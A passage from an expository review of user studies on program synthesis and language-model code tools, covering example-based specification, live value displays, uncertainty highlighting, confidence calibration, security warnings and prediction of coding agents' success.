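*Programming Not Only by Example* tests another way to deal with errors. The tool shows the value that each step of a program produces, and the programmer marks steps that the next program must keep or leave out.

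Suppose a programmer wants a program that finds the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string. The tool returns one that picks the alphabetically first pair, which happens to be right for every example so far. If she can give only examples, she has to think of a string such as "xyzzzy", where the most common pair, "zz", isn't the alphabetically first. If she can mark parts of the program, she can just reject the step that picks the alphabetically first pair.

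Some synthesized programs contain steps that never change the output, so no example can rule them out. Developers who could give only examples sometimes accepted correct programs with such steps, and in 22% of those sessions they had first tried and failed to improve the program. Others struggled with incorrect steps that kept returning. One complained that the tool "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do".

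The experiment divided 32 developers into three groups, which used examples, marks or both on up to three tasks.

| | Examples only | Marks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median seconds per round, depending on task | 71–168 | 50–61 | 54–96 |
| Average rounds, depending on task | 2–4 | 11–22 | 9 |
| Wrong programs among those accepted | 4 of 32 | 6 of 24 | 5 of 29 |

Marks made each round quicker, but people needed more rounds, so the total time did not change significantly. The group with only marks also accepted the highest share of wrong programs. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but a plausible reason is that marks only guide the search, while examples also test the program. Developers limited to marks saw the program's values for only the one example they had started with. The paper recommends offering both marks and examples.

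With Regae, users do more of their marking on the examples. *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who wants to match phone numbers that may begin with a plus sign. In the example "+91789", she marks the plus sign as literal, so that it matches only a plus sign, and the digits as general, so that they match any digits.

Regae can also generate new strings to test an expression. It converts the expression into a diagram of states, with arrows showing which characters lead from one state to the next. It changes single characters in the user's example to produce similar strings, some of which the expression accepts and some of which it rejects. It also follows every arrow at least once to find cases the user may not have considered, such as an empty string or a plus sign alone.

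Regae searches for strings that only one of two competing expressions accepts. For example, if the first allows a single plus sign and the second allows any number of them, only the second accepts "++91". FlashProg could present this difference to the user only if a string like "++91" appeared in the user's document.

Zhang and colleagues had 12 students do one task with these features and another with only counterexamples and marks on the program. All 12 succeeded with the new features, compared with four without them. The average time fell from 12.5 minutes to 7.3, counting unfinished tasks as the full 15 minutes. Participants rated their confidence in the expressions at 7 on a seven-point scale with the new features and 3.5 without.

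Seven of the 12 found it hard to decide which parts of a program to mark, and some lost time after a mistaken mark misdirected the search. A weakness of marking programs is that the user needs some idea of what the solution looks like, whereas to judge an example, such as whether "++91" is a valid phone number, she only needs to know what she wants.

Because all 12 of Regae's expressions were correct, the participants' high confidence in them was justified, but the study can't show whether they would have been less confident in a wrong one. They had a 15-minute tutorial on the features, whereas many of the novices described earlier used the labels late or not at all. Regae's perfect score here and its complete failure on the two harder tasks in the 2021 study suggest that success rates depend at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the design.

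### Interpreting examples as a person would

People who explain something by example choose informative examples and expect the listener to realize this. Most synthesizers check only which programs fit the examples and ignore how the user chose them. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) tested a tool that takes the user's choice into account, an approach they call pragmatic synthesis. They suggest that other built-in preferences, such as one for short programs, may widen the user-synthesizer gap if users find them unintuitive.

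They explain the idea with three cartoon faces: one plain, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. A speaker has to identify a face by saying "none", "glasses" or "hat". The word "glasses" fits two faces, but someone who meant the face with the hat would probably have said "hat". A sensible listener therefore chooses the face with only glasses.

The calculation has three steps:

1. A literal listener gives equal probability to every face that fits. "Glasses" gives each of the two faces a probability of 1/2, while "hat" identifies its face with certainty.
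2. A speaker chooses each word in proportion to how likely the literal listener is to pick the right face. For the face with both items, "glasses" scores 1/2 and "hat" scores 1, so the speaker says "glasses" a third of the time. For the face with only glasses, the speaker always says "glasses".
3. A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" compares these two probabilities, 1 and 1/3. The face with only glasses therefore gets a probability of 3/4, and the one with both items gets 1/4.

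Pragmatic synthesis treats a user's examples like words chosen to pick out one face from several, with programs in place of the faces. If a user gives the string "000", the tool ranks "only zeros" above "any mixture of zeros and ones", because a user who wanted a mixture would probably have included a one.

In an experiment with 30 people, participants who could give only strings that the expression should accept conveyed the right expression 95% of the time with the pragmatic tool and 51% with the ordinary one. Overall, participants needed 44% fewer examples with the pragmatic tool. With the ordinary tool, they had to resort to strings that the expression should reject, which they found mentally demanding to think of. The pragmatic tool thus met a natural expectation without teaching users anything about synthesizers.

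However, the baseline in this comparison may have been too weak. Vaithilingam and colleagues treat a traditional synthesizer as equally likely to return any program that fits the examples. Many real tools rank these programs, and good ranking might provide some of the same benefit.

Pragmatic synthesis is also hard to scale up. The experiment used 350 expressions made from zeros and ones, and 2,047 possible example strings. The tool had to consider every pairing of an expression with a string, more than 700,000 in all. No computer could do this for the sets of up to 10<sup>30</sup> programs that FlashProg's search can return.

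Another way to fit a tool to its users is to gather specifications from work the users would do anyway, as FlashFill and Blue-Pencil do. Users of such tools don't need to know what kind of specification to provide, but they can still overlook useful suggestions, as some Blue-Pencil users did.

Pragmatic synthesis also works poorly with these specifications. Someone who fills in the top row of a spreadsheet usually does so because it is at the top, not because it is informative. If the first few product codes happen to contain only zeros, a pragmatic tool might wrongly infer that every code should.

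Giving examples must also be worth the effort. Lee tested a tool for customizing web pages in which people could either type the results they wanted or choose the commands themselves. On six problems that needed several steps, typing results took an average of 34 seconds and choosing commands took 76. On seven single-step problems, neither method was consistently faster. One participant would still have chosen commands for a large data set, because the synthesizer might make mistakes.

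### How many examples are enough

A user who gives FlashFill two examples and accepts the whole column is assuming that two examples are enough. *SynGuar* calculates how many would be needed to justify such an assumption. It starts from a standard result in learning theory:

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of programs the tool could return, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. If the tool returns a program that fits more than m randomly chosen examples, the risk that its error rate on new inputs exceeds ε is below δ.

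A program that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>. There are at most |H| such programs, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|e<sup>−εm</sup>. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

For a million programs, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives (13.8 + 3.0)/0.05, which rounds up to 337 examples. For a single program chosen in advance, it gives only 60. The other 277 are needed because the synthesizer chooses among a million programs, some of which may fit the examples by luck.

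SynGuar reduces the number of examples needed by counting the programs that remain after each one. In one task, the tool has to put commas between the first four words of a text. About 10<sup>42</sup> programs fit the first example, and with ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.02, the formula would require another 2,018 examples. After 12 examples, only 18 programs remain and the formula requires 137 more, for a total of 149.

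The 137 examples have to be new. The 18 programs remain because they fit the first 12 examples, so those 12 cannot test them independently. SynGuar also needs a rule for when to stop eliminating programs and start this final test. Its default rule never uses more than twice as many examples as the best possible rule of the same type.

The researchers added SynGuar to two synthesizers that write programs for editing text. On average, the synthesizers needed 197 and 357 examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. One found the correct program for 14 of 16 tasks, and for none with only four random examples. The other solved 53 of 59 tasks, and 36 with only the two to ten examples supplied with each task. Most of this improvement presumably comes from having many more examples.

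Few people would type 149 examples to avoid writing a short program. The method is more useful when examples take almost no effort to produce, for instance when the goal is to reproduce an existing program that can generate as many correct outputs as needed.

Even then, the guarantee may be weaker than users expect. An error rate of 5% would mean 2,500 wrong cells in a column of 50,000 rows. Even with only 18 programs left, the formula would require about 340,000 examples, nearly seven times the number of rows, to guarantee an error rate of at most one in 50,000.

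The guarantee also requires that examples be drawn at random from the inputs the program will later receive. A user who picks awkward cases, such as "Ludwig van Beethoven" for the initials program, may find the right program with far fewer examples, but the formula no longer applies. Pragmatic synthesis, by contrast, needs examples that the user chose because they are informative. A tool cannot determine from the examples alone how they were chosen, so its designers would have to ask users or tell them how to choose.

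## Designs tested on language-model code tools

Users of language-model code tools need more help with code that looks fine but may be wrong than with failed searches. Most designs for these tools therefore try to make errors in a particular piece of code easier to find. Others address users' beliefs about how to phrase a request or which tasks to give the tool.

Reliance improves if users accept less incorrect code without rejecting more correct code, or accept more correct code without also accepting more incorrect code. Higher confidence is an improvement only when the code is correct.

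### Turning code back into a request

Users can ask for a spreadsheet calculation in many ways, but only some of them work. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built an Excel add-in to help users find one that works, a problem they call "abstraction matching" in *What It Wants Me To Say*. The user types a request, Codex writes Python code for it, and the add-in runs the code without showing it. The add-in then translates the code back into short English steps, which the user can edit and submit as a new request. This method, which they call grounded abstraction matching, is meant to correct users' mistaken beliefs about the specification by showing them an effective way to phrase the request they just made.

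In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts, with one column for each astronaut's hours in space and another for their missions, separated by commas. She types "calculate average mission length". Some cells in the resulting column are empty, and the steps show why. The first only adds a column for the answers, and the second is "column 'Space Flight (hr)' divided by count 'STS' from column 'Missions'".

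The code counts only flights labeled "STS", the label for Space Shuttle flights, so it divides by zero for anyone who never flew on the Shuttle. The journalist changes the second step to count the commas and add one, submits it, and gets the right averages.

Without the steps, she might have corrected the empty cells and missed other errors. Joseph Acaba, for example, spent 3,307 hours in space on one Shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, so his average is 1,653.5 hours per mission. The faulty code would give 3,307, which looks plausible. If everyone in the table had flown on the Shuttle at least once, there would have been no empty cells to make her suspicious.

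The add-in derives the steps by analysing the code, so they describe what ran. They are less reliable as requests to the model. When Liu and colleagues fed steps back to the model, the new code gave the same output about 85% of the time, so a user who copies the recommended wording can still get a different result.

In the user study, 12 people had these steps and another 12 had a version with general advice, such as to break the task into parts and specify the form of the result. Everyone completed all three tasks. People with the steps took 33 minutes on average and needed about 11 requests in total, compared with 28 minutes and 8 requests for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

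The steps seemed to change how people responded to errors. Participants who saw the steps built on a partial answer 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group. In a task to count the Super Bowls that New Orleans had won, one participant saw from the steps that the code had searched the column of host cities, and redirected it to the column of winners. Seven of the 12 also picked up wording from the steps, which suggests that they were learning what kind of specification worked. Nobody tested whether they could write better requests after the steps were removed.

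The evidence about reliance is weaker. In interviews, participants said the steps increased their trust, and one said they became more confident and "less worried" with use. But since everyone finished with an acceptable answer, the study can't show whether the steps would also have made people more confident in a wrong one. The tables had only about 25 rows, so participants could check many of the results by eye.

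### Displaying values while the code runs

Users can also find errors by watching what the code does to real input. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes LEAP, a Python editor that displays the value of each variable beside the generated code and updates the values as the user edits. The team that built LEAP included developers of SnipPy. In the cost model, this reduces *v*, the time needed for a check, so checking becomes worthwhile more often even if the user's opinion of the tool stays the same.

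Ferdowsi and colleagues gave eight participants the display. Nine others had to press a button to run the code and add print statements to see intermediate values. For each of two tasks, participants had five AI suggestions to choose from. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, taking the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the suggestions did this correctly. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs, which two of the suggestions did correctly.

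On the letter task, three of the nine participants without the display unknowingly submitted code that broke the rule about ties. On the dog task, three of the nine ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. Nobody with the display had either problem. On each task, a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.206). The six failures involved five people, and comparing five out of nine with none out of eight would give a significant difference (p = 0.03). But that calculation combines two kinds of failure, and choosing it after seeing the results makes it weaker evidence.

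Ferdowsi and colleagues classify the accepted errors as over-reliance, which is reasonable, and the timeouts as under-reliance, which is more doubtful. Someone who runs out of time while comparing suggestions hasn't rejected them, so the timeouts show that checking was slow but not that participants expected too little of the tool.

How participants found the error is better evidence for the design. Five of the eight participants with the display found it by noticing in the intermediate values that two pairs of letters had the same count. Only one participant without the display found it that way.

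The display does not seem to have simply reassured people. On the letter task, the median participant without it strongly agreed that their solution worked on inputs they had seen, while the median participant with it agreed. For other inputs, the median was "agree" without the display and "neutral" with it. These differences were not significant, but lower confidence made sense on a task where every suggestion contained an error.

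The researchers had supplied a test string that contained a tie. With a string that had a single most common pair, every value on the screen would have looked right. A live display can reveal an error only on inputs that someone tries, and it needs inputs small enough to inspect and a complete program that runs. It does little to help a user who has found an error but doesn't know how to fix it.

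### Highlighting code that may be wrong

Reviewers could work faster if the tool marked the parts of the code most likely to be wrong. A language model already assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that it generates, so a tool could highlight the improbable ones. However, many improbable tokens are fine. In the initials program, a variable could reasonably be called `letters`, `initials` or `parts`, so each name may get a low probability although all three work. A model can also assign a very high probability to a wrong token.

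In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared highlighting improbable tokens with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. Thirty programmers each did three short Python tasks, starting from Codex's faulty code. They had no highlights on one task, improbable tokens highlighted on another, and predicted edits on the third. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of text.

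| Average result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken, with a limit of 10 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

When predicted edits were highlighted, participants were significantly faster than when improbable tokens were highlighted, and they added significantly less code than with no highlights. Highlighting predicted edits saved some effort, but the study does not establish that it led to better code, because the differences in tests passed were not significant. Highlighting improbable tokens had no clear benefit.

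Participants left 74% of the highlighted tokens unchanged when the highlights marked improbable tokens, but only 35% when the highlights marked predicted edits. The difference was sensible, because the predicted edits mostly marked real mistakes.

To predict edits, Vasconcelos and colleagues had six people correct each piece of code, with tests to help them, and highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet, perhaps by learning from records of other programmers' edits. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what good highlights could achieve than of what a product's highlights would achieve.

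Even these highlights missed an error. One task was to write a number in base 7, and Codex's code added an unwanted zero to every answer. The design highlighted only that zero. Deleting it made the code pass every test, but the code would still have failed in one case the tests did not cover. A user who assumed that unhighlighted code was correct would not have looked for the remaining error.

### What a confidence score can add

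A tool could also give each function a single score for how likely it is to be correct. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the code is correct, so about 80% of the functions scored at 80% should be correct.

Suppose a tool writes 200 functions and scores half of them at 96% and half at 60%. If the scores are calibrated, 96 of the first hundred and 60 of the second are correct. With the times from the earlier worked example, a programmer should skip the check above 95%, so she accepts the first hundred unread and checks the rest. This takes an average of 15 minutes per function, about half a minute less than the 15.6 minutes it would take if she had no scores and checked everything.

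Now suppose the tool is overconfident, and only 80 of the functions scored at 96% are correct. If she believes the scores, she spends an average of 27 minutes per function, compared with 18 if she ignores them and checks everything. In this example, trusting a bad score wastes far more time than trusting a good one saves. Trusting the scores would make more sense if checking took longer or errors mattered less.

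A useful confidence score has to be well calibrated and also higher for correct code than for incorrect code. If 78% of a tool's functions are correct, the tool could score every function at 78% and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help anyone decide which functions to check. A designer who knows that functions scored at 96% are correct only 80% of the time can relabel them, but relabelling cannot separate correct code from incorrect code that received the same score.

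The study of overconfident failure found that better models do not automatically provide better confidence scores, but a separate model may do so. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research by Shrivastava and colleagues in which estimates from models trained to predict another model's confidence were often better calibrated than the confidence that model stated. That result is not specific to code and predates the models of 2026.

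### What developers thought of trust indicators

In *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explored what might help developers judge a tool. They first interviewed 17 Copilot users in the summer of 2022. Many based their trust on their own experience with the tool, which could be a poor guide. One decided to stop reading multi-line suggestions after finding an early one unhelpful. This developer thought it took three good suggestions to build trust and one bad one to lose it.

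The researchers then showed 12 other developers slides with mock-ups of possible features. Some displayed the model's confidence in a whole solution, in individual tokens, or in its familiarity with a file. Others were dashboards showing how much a developer had used the tool and how often they had accepted its suggestions, with a breakdown by file. The mock-ups also included controls for choosing when the tool should make suggestions and which files it should consider.

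Developers thought the confidence indicators could help them decide where to look. One would be more careful in a file unfamiliar to the model, and another would start a review at the highlighted tokens. But the second developer saw little use in a score for the whole solution, because even a solution with 20% confidence might need only five lines changed. A correctness score does not measure how easy code is to repair, so code with a low score can still save time. A third developer worried that people would accept code with a high score without thinking and reject valid code with a low one.

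Some developers liked the dashboards because they would show the tool's practical benefits. One said that a figure for time saved would make them depend on the tool more. That extra reliance would be justified only if the figure was accurate, and the trials described earlier show how hard time savings are to measure. Acceptance rates are an even worse basis for trust, since a developer who accepts everything unread will have a rate of 100%. The proposed dashboard compared that rate with the model's confidence, but this would not reveal the problem because neither number measures whether the code was right.

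Several developers thought that seeing the controls' available settings would also teach them what the tool could do, which might correct mistaken beliefs about its scope.

Wang and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that the dashboard helped developers form accurate expectations, although they write that it "proved to be effective" in doing so. Nobody used a working version or compared developers' expectations with the tool's performance, and the researchers state that they did not set out to measure effectiveness. The reactions to the dashboard are useful for choosing which features to test.

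### Security warnings and reminders

Designers can remind users to consider security or warn them that AI-generated code may be unsafe. *From Preventive to Reactive* describes an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues tested both security prompts and warnings. They altered ChatGPT's responses and observed what developers did with insecure code. Developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as using MD5, a hashing method with well-known weaknesses, and did not check them properly. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code, but the paper gives no separate result for the warnings.

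A drop in the use of insecure code is a benefit, but it does not by itself show that developers' judgement has improved, because a message that made them distrust all AI-generated code would have the same effect. To test whether judgement has improved, a study must also include secure suggestions and check that developers still accept them.

A reminder can also work without changing what anyone believes. *From Preventive to Reactive* reports that none of its 15 engineers included security requirements in their first prompt, although some had just described the relevant dangers in an interview. A question about security when they wrote the prompt might have helped these engineers, but they would have learned nothing new from a general statement that AI makes mistakes.

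Timing also matters because the same engineers trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree. A warning that appeared only when the tool wrote code for logins or encryption would at least show them where more care was justified. A warning on all code would not help them distinguish the two, and they might soon stop noticing it.

### When explanations make wrong code more convincing

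Many of these designs aim to make code easier to understand, but that may also make it more persuasive, whether or not it is right. There is some evidence for this. One participant in the LEAP study who accepted wrong code had relied on its comments, the first of which falsely stated that the code resolved ties alphabetically. In the study of assertions by Kaufman and colleagues, poor comments raised programmers' confidence and made their judgements less accurate. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that a model's confidence scores could mislead people about the quality of its output.

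Counting a programmer's right decisions can hide this harm. Suppose that 80 of 100 functions are correct. Without explanations, she accepts 72 of the correct functions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 82 right decisions. With explanations, she accepts 78 of the correct functions and 14 of the wrong ones, so she makes 84 right decisions but accepts four more errors. If each accepted error wastes 150 minutes and each rejected function takes 30 minutes to write by hand, the four extra errors add 600 minutes and the ten fewer rejections save 300, so the explanations add 300 minutes of work in total. Studies should therefore report separately how often people accept correct and wrong code.

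The objection applies most strongly to text that can be false regardless of what the code does, such as comments, a model's account of its own reasoning, or an agent's report of its work. It applies less to values from a running program, which show what the code did, and to the steps in the Excel add-in, which come from the code itself. A user can still overlook an error in either, but neither can show a rule for ties that the code doesn't contain.

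Explanations are also more likely to help if they make it easier to check the code than to take it on trust. Ferdowsi and colleagues interpret their results this way, and cite earlier research linking the effort a checking method takes to how well it reduces over-reliance. In the letter task, some of the five suggestions returned different answers for the same string. Two of the participants who accepted an error had run only one suggestion, so they did not see the answers differ. A tool could run all five and show where the answers differ, much as FlashProg's questions do for programs that fit the same examples.

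### Predicting an agent's success from the task

Before handing a task to an agent, a developer needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed. An average benchmark score doesn't tell her this, so she has to generalize from other tasks she has seen the agent do, and people often generalize badly. Researchers have tried to predict success from features of the task instead.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each agent has an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and

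P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for its language model and one for its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. They estimate the difficulty of a new task from its description, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution. In their model, an agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of completing a task with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance of completing one with a difficulty of 2.

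In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analysed 45,769 tasks that an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted several times. For each task, they predicted whether at least one attempt would succeed.

Both studies measure accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

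| Study | Information used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, new tasks from four benchmarks | All task features | 0.76–0.84 |
| | Task description only | 0.71–0.79 |
| | Agent's average success rate only | 0.66–0.73 |
| Ge and colleagues, two entirely new benchmarks | All agent and task features | 0.67–0.74 |
| Al-Haque and Johnson | All task features | 0.86 |
| | Repository and task description | 0.84 |
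| | Task description only | 0.60 |

These figures probably overstate how much the predictions would help a developer choose tasks for her own agent. Predicting from each agent's average success rate alone already gives an AUC of 0.66 to 0.73 on the four benchmarks in the first study, because it ranks strong agents above weak ones. That ranking does not help a developer who has only one agent.

In the second study, the best predictors included how many lines the reference solution deleted and how many separate places it changed, which a developer can't know until somebody has solved the problem. She does know the size and structure of her repository, and those features combined with the description gave an AUC of 0.84. But Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, with an average of 29 tasks per repository, so the training data usually included other tasks from the test repositories.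 The model may have learned which repositories the agent did well in, which would not help a developer decide between two tasks in the same repository.

Even accurate predictions may save little time. About a third of the tasks in this study failed on every attempt. If handing over such a task and checking the result wastes 9 minutes, as in the worked example, knowing exactly which tasks will fail would save an average of only 3 minutes across all tasks. It would save much more if developers would otherwise tend to retry those tasks or accept the failed work.

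Al-Haque and Johnson suggest that difficulty scores could help developers decide how far to rely on an agent for a particular task, but they did not test this. Ge and colleagues intended their predictions mainly for people who design benchmarks and build agents. Neither group showed its predictions to developers, so their results don't show whether the scores would change or improve developers' decisions about what to delegate.

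### Predicting failure after the agent has started

An agent's early actions might reveal whether it is on the right track. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 147,002 recorded runs. These included many repeated attempts at the same tasks, which make it possible to distinguish a hard task from a bad attempt.

In the main collection, a model that used counts from the task description and the first 20,000 tokens of the run predicted success with an AUC of 0.61. The description alone gave 0.57, on repositories that the model had not seen. For comparisons between successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. Within the first 20,000 tokens, 88% of the runs had executed tests and 33% had edited code. A small language model trained to read the transcripts did no better, and its probabilities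 were less accurate, by a standard measure, than a constant prediction of 50%.

A predictor can score well across tasks and still give no information specific to the attempt in progress. Srinivasan and colleagues predicted each attempt's outcome from the success rate of other attempts at the same task. This prediction scored 0.97 across all tasks but 0.50 within a task. A warning based on such a predictor would mostly indicate that the task was hard, which the user could have learned before the agent started.

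The signs became only slightly clearer later in the runs. In the main collection, the AUC for attempts at the same task rose to 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going.

Restarting low-scoring attempts usually solved fewer tasks than letting them continue. The researchers replayed the recorded runs with a limit of 75,000 tokens and restarted the lower-scoring half of attempts after 20,000. In the main collection, this solved 42% of tasks, compared with 46% when every attempt continued. Continuing also solved more tasks in the other three collections. A restart discards what the agent has learned about the code and leaves fewer tokens for the new attempt.

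These results concern automatic monitors and open-weight models. A developer who knows the project might notice that an agent is editing the wrong file, which a count of its actions would miss. She could then correct the agent without starting again. If she stops the run, keeping the work already done may help. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier system, *FailFast–RestartSmart*, that solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts, 66.8% when it restarted failing runs from scratch, and 71.8% when it restarted them but kept their edits.
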